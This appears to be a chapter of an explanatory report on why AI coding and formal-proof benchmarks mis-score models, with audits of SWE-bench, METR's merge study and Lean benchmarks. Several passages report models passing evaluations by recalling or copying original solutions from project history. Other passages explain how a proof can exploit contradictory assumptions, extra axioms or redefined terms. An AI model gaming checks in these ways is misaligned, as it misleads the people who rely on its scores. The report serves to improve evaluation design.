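The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. It then edits the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the harness scores the edited project with two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
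- Regression tests pass both before and after a proper fix. They show whether the change has broken something else.

The change, or patch, passes only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of 200 regression tests therefore fails, just as a patch that does nothing would.

The tests for an issue usually come from the developers who wrote the original fix, so the tests check whether a new patch behaves like the original at the points those developers chose to test. This is often a good way to tell whether the issue is fixed, but the developers were checking their own patch and had no reason to allow for different ones.

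### Why tests err in both directions

Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, which is a false acceptance because the program wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. If another test requires the error message "year must be positive" for negative years, a correct program whose message is "the year has to be positive" fails. This is a false rejection unless the task specified the wording.

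Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. High coverage doesn't rule out false acceptances. The faulty leap-year program has a single line, so one test gives it 100% coverage. Its fault is a missing rule about centuries, and coverage only measures whether existing code runs.

Adding tests can only make a suite stricter, because a program has to pass all of them. Extra tests catch more wrong programs, but each one may also check for a detail that the task never required. In 2023, researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, 80-fold, and pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also cite a study of MBPP, a similar set, in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set were wrong. Other studies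 in their survey show that patches known to be incorrect can pass some benchmarks' test suites.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independent reviews for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted scores on it in most announcements of new models.

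OpenAI re-examined the set in February 2026. It chose 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. The task counts here follow from OpenAI's percentages:

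| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can require a particular implementation. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers write to state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave an example in which the variable `a` has a hint marking it as text, and asked for the diagram to show "a : String".

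The original developers added a function named `get_annotation` to read the hints, and their test file begins by importing it. The issue never mentions the name. Suppose a model writes an equally good function called `read_type_hint`, and pyreverse now draws the right diagram. When the harness runs the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file runs, so the patch fails before anything has checked the diagram.

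One task in the benchmark comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original patch fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate among audited tasks can't be applied to the full set, which would give 297 flawed tasks, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests must at least accept the kind of solution that o3 writes.

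The audit reveals much less about false acceptances. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with weak tests would be among the 362 that nobody reviewed.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI had begun the audit partly to find out why progress had slowed. Models have since scored higher than 83.6%. The website Tech Jack Solutions lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, taken from an independent leaderboard. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered close to impossible.

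### What the models had already seen

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the original solution. SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, and AI companies train their models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the website framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of that name might have been added around Django 4.1, which was correct.

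To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set, with 15 turns to vary its approach. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of both the description and the fix.

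GPT-5 could see the original fix during these conversations and might have leaked details, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed won't necessarily use it during a normal evaluation. The Django case is better evidence that models can draw on their training this way during an evaluation, because GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while working on the task. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

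Flaws in the tests distort scores more when a model has seen the original patch, because the tests then favor memory over programming skill. For example, a model that has seen the Pylint fix can name its function `get_annotation`, as the tests require, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the fix may well fail.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP in which models did far better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. This resemblance may not explain the whole difference, since common programming problems are probably easier as well as more frequent in training data.

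OpenAI competes with the other companies on these leaderboards, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But its own model is prominent in the evidence, which makes the findings more credible. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the flawed tasks and recalculate the scores.

### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. This benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, but they also come from the history of real projects, and hidden tests still decide whether a patch passes.

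OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, when it audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which took place in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its project and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

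OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't state.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

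In its February audit, OpenAI called underspecified prompts "wide test cases". The problem is a mismatch between the prompt and the tests, so a benchmark maker could fix it by changing either, although the new name suggests that the prompt is at fault.

The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Even 9.4% may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are not a good way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, and the 445 tasks it didn't flag got no closer review.

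Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also found more false rejections than false acceptances when it audited SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers (25% and 8%). These appear to be shares of all the attempts it reviewed, since they add up to the one-third of verdicts that VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported as wrong. Datacurve benefits from making SWE-Bench Pro look bad, but its figures are broadly in line with OpenAI's.

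### How a model can pass broken tasks

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones.

A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it would have passed 105 broken tasks by the engineers' count of 249, or 56 by the agents' count of 200. If it failed any sound tasks, it passed even more broken ones.

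There are several possible explanations, and more than one is probably at work:

- Some broken tasks are too easy. If low-coverage tests are the fault, a model can pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers put about 69 tasks in this group. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of the 105 would need another explanation.
- The model may guess the unstated requirement. Projects have habits in how they name functions and word error messages, and a model that reads the surrounding code can often follow them.
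- The model may remember the original solution. OpenAI found less evidence of this than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But its own announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 noted "evidence of memorization" beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, as Ganhotra points out.
- The model may find the solution during the task. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the answer from the project's own history of changes.
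- Some tasks may not be broken, or not badly enough to matter. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, which shows how much depends on judgment.

The jump from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large for these causes alone to explain, and models did become much better programmers over those months. But we can't tell from the final score how much of the gain came from skill. The score may also hide differences in skill between models, because a model that guesses or copies well can score higher than one that solves more of the sound tasks.

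### Passing, being correct and being merged

Even a perfect set of tests for the requested behaviour would leave out much of what developers care about. When the maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a change, or accept it into the official code, they also consider whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The patches covered 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave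 their main reason.

They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged years before, and approved only about 68% of them. Part of any rejection rate therefore reflects differences of opinion or changes in standards. To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

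After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. They rejected many patches for poor code quality. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the issue, so the tests had also accepted some patches that were incorrect.

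The standard for success can greatly change an estimate of what a model can do. METR estimated the length of task that Claude 4.5 Sonnet completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. Both figures rely on extrapolation because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

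METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises the work after comments from the maintainers. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the study was lenient in some ways, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The evidence that the gap was widening over time is weak, and it largely disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best at the time.

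One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this by giving them 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). With only 27 issues, though, a true rate as high as 19% would be compatible with METR's result. OpenAI's reviewers were also looking for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular model's patch was good enough to merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and still deserve rejection for another reason.

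A patch can therefore meet any one of three standards (passing the tests, being correct or being good enough to merge) without meeting the other two. The third example in this table comes from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but any later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

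| Patch or program | Passes the tests? | Correct? | Would maintainers merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good Pylint fix whose function has a different name | No | Yes | Probably |
| A leap-year function that only checks divisibility by 4 | Yes, if no test covers a year such as 1900 | No | No |
| Long warnings that only partly use the new function | Yes, if the tests check only the output | Yes | No |
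| The original human-written fixes in METR's study | Yes | Presumably | About 68% of them |

A score on SWE-bench Verified measures the first of these standards. Readers who take a score of 60% to mean that the model could resolve 60% of a project's issues assume that the score also measures the third.

### Better tests

As with short answers, the simplest fix is to state in the prompt whatever the tests require. If the Pylint issue had specified a function called `get_annotation`, the test would have been fair. But the prompt then reveals part of the design, and as specifications get longer, they resemble the requests developers actually get less and less.

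Another way to check tests is to run them on solutions other than the original one. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, does this for its benchmark FrontierCode. Project maintainers write the tasks and spend more than 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the first passes or the second fails, the scoring criteria need revision. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false acceptances and in another as fewer errors of either kind.

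FrontierCode can also have a language model edit the test files to match the names and wording in the submitted patch. The harness then runs the edited tests as usual. In the Pylint case, the model could replace `get_annotation` with `read_type_hint` in the import line. This would prevent many false rejections, but the model might introduce new errors by changing what a test checks.

Language models are less reliable when they write tests from scratch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model wrote extra tests to strengthen existing suites. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the reference solution.

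FrontierCode uses automatic tests wherever they work and adds checks for other things maintainers care about. The harness runs the tests the model wrote on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code can't detect the bug. Another check limits which files a patch may change. A model judge assesses qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any criterion designated a blocker scores zero.

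The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), deliberately includes requirements that the prompt leaves out. In one example, the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code, and the model is expected to fix it there and also find and fix the same bug in a closely related part. This closely resembles the fault that OpenAI found in the SymPy task, where tests covered issues that the description didn't mention. The difference is whether a competent developer could work out the requirement from the prompt and the existing code. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro made the same distinction, and their differing counts suggest that it isn't always easy to apply.

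Original patches are also unreliable as reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the original developers overlooked. In one project, an AI agent checking the reference solution found a security flaw in the project's own code.

### Fresher tasks and better records

Better tests don't help much if the model has already seen the answer. DeepSWE uses 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid public solutions. According to Epoch AI, each task also has a handwritten verifier that checks the program's observable behaviour, whatever its implementation. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on licensed company code that has never been on the public internet. The benchmark has only ten tasks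 so far, so one faulty task could shift a score by up to ten points. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in the public ones.

Benchmarks also need maintenance. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a query for the PostgreSQL database system, but the tests required the dialect of another system, Spark. Other faults came from changes in outside software or limits on computing power. After the repairs, one agent's score rose by 12.1%, and each task has now been solved by at least one model. Publishing the tasks helped, because many of the corrections began as user reports.

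Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an "audit trail" covering how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the makers did to limit exposure. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part. This would take little extra work for a company that has already done the audit. The proposal would also apply to the internal benchmarks that AI companies increasingly quote, which nobody outside can check.

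### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

By November 2026, the coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combined FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of technical questions about code. It used neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro. Several of the scores in this table come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which compares the company's coding model with its rivals.

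| Benchmark | High score in 2026 | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) | At least 16% of tasks flawed; models have seen solutions |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% | About 30% of tasks broken |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% (SWE-2) | Little room left to separate the best models |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | Tests cover behaviour, so code quality goes largely unmeasured |
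| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Very detailed prompts, unlike most requests to a programmer |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Private tasks; partly scored by a model judge |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Only ten tasks |

FrontierCode 2.0 comes closest to measuring whether maintainers would merge a patch, and it separates the leading models well. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were about 7 points apart on the previous version and are 19 points apart on this one. The benchmark's maker also sells one of the ranked models, SWE-2, but this is less worrying because SWE-2 scores 23.9%, far behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis runs its own 132-task version and gives zero to any attempt in which it detects that the model gained forbidden access to the solution.

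## What a machine-checked proof does and does not certify

A formal proof covers every case of the claim it proves, whereas a test suite runs a program only on the inputs that somebody chose. A proof therefore provides stronger assurance than any other automatic check, but only for the claim as written in the proof language, which can differ from the claim its author intended.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

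Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. This line is a complete theorem with its proof:

`theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that n + n is even for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof, which comes after `:=`, uses n as the value of r and `rfl` to assert that the two sides are then the same.

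The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the proof establishes the statement. Here it unfolds the definition of "even", puts n in place of r and confirms that n + n equals n + n. A long proof may have many thousands of steps, and the kernel checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules. People rarely write out all the steps. They use commands called tactics to find them, and the kernel checks the result. If a tactic or the AI model that chose it makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel and the axioms, which are the claims the proof uses without proving.

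An evaluation gives the model a formal statement followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the model has to replace with a proof. Lean can check the proof without an answer key, regardless of how the model found it, so researchers also use proof checkers inside systems that search for solutions.

### Five steps and one guarantee

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the path from a problem to a score into five steps:

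1. Somebody poses an informal problem in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement.
3. The tested model writes a proof.
4. **The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement.**
5. The harness counts the passes and reports a score.

The kernel guarantees only step 4, and the original problem may already be wrong at step 1. For example, one problem in the audit gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped, an error that translation into Lean cannot fix.

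The harness can also count a proof that the kernel never checked. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in a tactic called `apply?` could make Lean drop a theorem before the kernel checked it, without reporting an error. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek reported for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

Most faults arise at step 2, in the translation.

### Statements that miss their meaning

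Lean requires every function to return a value for every input. The natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction on them returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. For example, 2 − 3 is 0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a problem in which a quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180 on day t, for days 1 to 6. The task is to find when P is 160, which happens on day 2 because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal version makes t a natural number, so Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, as it does on all six days. This makes the formal statement, that P is 160 exactly when t is 2, false, so no one could complete the task, however skilled at mathematics.

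Division has a similar convention, under which any number divided by zero is 0. In Lean, x = 0 therefore satisfies 1/x = 0, an equation with no solution in ordinary mathematics. Lean also drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers. Another problem asks for the smallest whole number n for which 1/2 is less than n/9. The correct answer is 5, but in the formal version 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer in Lean is 9.

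These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, and they mean mathematicians don't have to attach a condition to every division. But whoever writes a formal statement has to add the condition wherever it matters.

Authors also leave out conditions that the original problem contains. In one olympiad problem, the task is to prove that the segments joining 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early formal version didn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement was false.

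A missing condition can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that T maps onto the whole range of T, and in which T sends only zero to zero. The formal version omits "finite-dimensional", which they describe as essential, but the claim also holds in infinite dimensions because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. The formal statement is more general than the exercise, so proving it also proves the exercise, though perhaps by a harder route.

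It matters whether a formal statement is weaker or stronger than the original. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), which describes a scheme for grading formal proofs, uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b. If the formal version requires both numbers to be at least 1, the kernel will accept a proof that doesn't cover pairs containing a number below 1. Extra assumptions weaken a theorem, and so does omitting part of the conclusion. In one olympiad problem, contestants must prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal, but several formal versions include only the inequality.

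Leaving out a condition makes a problem easier when the condition applies to something the model has to find. For example, one exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a particular kind of subgroup for some prime p. The formal version doesn't require p to be prime, so a model can choose p = 1, which makes the claim trivial.

Contradictory assumptions are the most harmful because they make anything provable. Suppose a theorem's assumptions imply both that n is even and that it isn't. Since n is even, either n is even or 1 = 2. But n is not even, so 1 = 2. The same argument works for any other conclusion.

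An early version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory assumptions. The problem is about a repeating infinite word of a's and b's, and N is its smallest period, the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, but 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 letters always leaves it unchanged. A model could use this contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines, without any reasoning about words. The kernel correctly accepts such a proof, because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Excluding 0 fixes the statement.

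Faulty formal statements also affect research. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of number 124 in a well-known list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common these faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for known hazards. When one of these programs finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator can't be zero, and it reports a finding only if it fails. They ran the programs on five popular benchmarks, including copies that other groups had modified:

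| Benchmark | Problems | Versions audited | Findings | Mechanically proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (olympiad to undergraduate) | 5,560 | 2 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F (olympiad level) | 488 | 7 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench (competitions and textbooks) | 325 | 1 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 371 | 2 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 100 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 4,833 | 398 |

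Dividing the number of findings by the number of problems does not give an error rate. Most findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. When the researchers labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, they judged 42 to be real. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and a fault that appears in several versions of a benchmark counts each time. For example, two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements in a different arrangement, and each adds the same 74 findings to the total.

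The 398 proven findings also need careful interpretation. Exactly half are axioms in ProverBench, which are claims assumed without proof. Such an axiom is a serious flaw in a test because a model could cite it instead of proving anything, but the claim itself may be true. One axiom the researchers flag is that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, which is correct. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, which are specific values that make the formal statement false.

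The programs also miss faults. They can't tell that a statement covers only half of the original problem, because they never read the original.

Modified copies of miniF2F differ even in the mathematics, and papers often don't specify which version they used. For a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, one version has the inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, while another takes the square root of the whole left side, which changes the answer.

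Faulty statements can raise or lower a score. The researchers hand-corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two small proving models had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. The faults had therefore lowered both models' scores, and they would lower a stronger model's score more. By contrast, repairs to ProofNet, whose original version contains weakened statements, lowered the models' pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

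A perfect score shows that none of a benchmark's formal statements is impossible to prove, as FORALL-LEAN-AGENT's did for PutnamBench. Some of those statements could still be easier than the competition problems they came from.

### Which theorem did the models prove?

In 2026, OpenAI's models proved in Lean that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

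On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the informal argument. The committee didn't need to search the proof for gaps. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians before the committee released the Lean proof on 10 November. Until then, outsiders could not run the kernel or read the statement.

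In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory its models had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them, which showed that the models had built the right theory.

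The committee's statement doesn't specify what the first theorem lacked, but such a gap could have arisen because of how mathematicians define a quantum field theory. They use a list of axioms, and many different theories can satisfy the same list. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already proved in Lean that a far simpler theory, whose particles never interact, satisfies one of the standard lists. A theorem that established only the existence of "a theory satisfying these axioms" therefore wouldn't single out Yang–Mills.

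The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. The kernel can't detect this because it has no record of who discovered what.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why the exact statement proved matters even when the formal version is faithful. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found a "singularity", a point at which the flow breaks down. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, resolves the official prize problem. A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. C and D say that a flow can break down, but they allow a smooth outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved C and D, starting with a fluid at rest. A fluid at rest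 stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the force is essential to the result. Someone who read only that "the equations can blow up" might think OpenAI had also settled the case without a force, which C and D leave open.

A formal theorem can also depend on results that nobody has checked in Lean. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture in geometry, with much of the argument checked in Lean. The formal version assumes up to 17 results from earlier papers, so the kernel certifies only that the theorem follows from those results. The formal statement lists these assumptions, so a reader can look up each one.

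Mathematicians want a proof to help them understand a result as well as establish that it is true. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but expected the path to human understanding to be arduous. The institute awards its prizes partly for "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", which the kernel doesn't supply.

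### Safeguards and what each one catches

Benchmark makers and reviewers can guard against different faults with different checks:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the axioms | Missing proofs, invented assumptions, reliance on unchecked code | A faithful proof of the wrong statement |
| Comparing with a trusted copy of the statement | A model that changes the theorem or its definitions | Mistakes in the trusted copy |
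| Testing for empty statements | Contradictory assumptions, trivial claims | Statements that are meaningful but wrong |
| Testing with numbers | False equations and inequalities | Faults at values the test didn't try; claims that a program can't evaluate |
| Proving auxiliary theorems | Definitions that behave unexpectedly | Properties that nobody thought to test |
| Expert reading | Differences in meaning | Whatever the reader overlooks |

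Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, so a harness can reject any proof that uses others. This also blocks the `native_decide` tactic, which runs compiled code and trusts the result. Compiler bugs have allowed people to use it to "prove" false statements.

A model could also pass by changing the problem. If it redefined "even" so that every number counts as even, the theorem at the start of this section would look the same but would no longer be about even numbers. The Lean community's program `comparator` checks the submitted statement and the definitions it depends on against a trusted copy.

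*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. The test exposed a faulty theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source orders the zeros by their distance from the origin, but the formal version assumed they were ordered by their real parts, which is impossible. Every model judge in the study had accepted the formal version as faithful. The test needs a finished proof, so benchmark makers can't run it on unsolved problems.

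One numerical test plugs values into a formula and compares the two sides. It caught a false inequality that the translator had copied faithfully from a faulty source. Comparing the source with the Lean version would not have revealed the error. In one existing dataset, the test flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct, and expert review confirmed a defect in all 41.

Auxiliary theorems test whether a definition behaves as it should. Someone who defines "prime" in Lean can prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. If the definition admits 1, the proof that 1 is not prime will fail. But proving these theorems does not prove the main one. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a session in which a DeepSeek model produced 21 auxiliary theorems, all of which passed the kernel, but did not prove the target theorem.

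People still need to read the formal statements, and model judges can take over only part of that work. On ProofNet, Mei and Douglas found that 14.8% of the statements GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong according to expert-audited labels. Combining model judges with Mei and Douglas's mechanical tests cut this to 9.2%, but raised the share of correct statements flagged from 8.0% with GPT-5.5 alone to 14.7%. That is a sensible trade-off if a person reviews the flagged statements. Newer models can be stricter. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study in which GPT-6 Sol never accepted a weakened statement but recognised only 52.4% of the properly formalised ones.

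Mickus and Petkevičius also read the statements in a project on multiplying whole numbers faster than the best previous algorithms. The project's website marked five of its ten main goals as "Proved". All five theorems had passed the kernel, but only three established the full claim, while the other two covered only particular constants.

How much work it takes to read a theorem's formal statement depends on how many new definitions it needs. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long and uses definitions that many mathematicians have examined. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory needs far more new definitions, which is one reason a committee of experts needed weeks. Most benchmark problems are closer to the first case, so a benchmark's maker can have somebody read every statement before release. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend recording the versions of Lean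 and Mathlib, because a later change to a definition can alter what an old statement means.

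## Scoring work that has no deterministic check

Suppose a small company asks a lawyer whether it can leave a lease early. One good memo might recommend negotiating and another might recommend serving formal notice, so no answer key can cover both. Experienced lawyers would disagree about how much risk the company should take. If the landlord sues, the court's ruling may show whether the advice was sound, but only years later. A program also can't judge the memo one sentence at a time, because an accurate summary of the lease is useless if the advice at the end ignores it.

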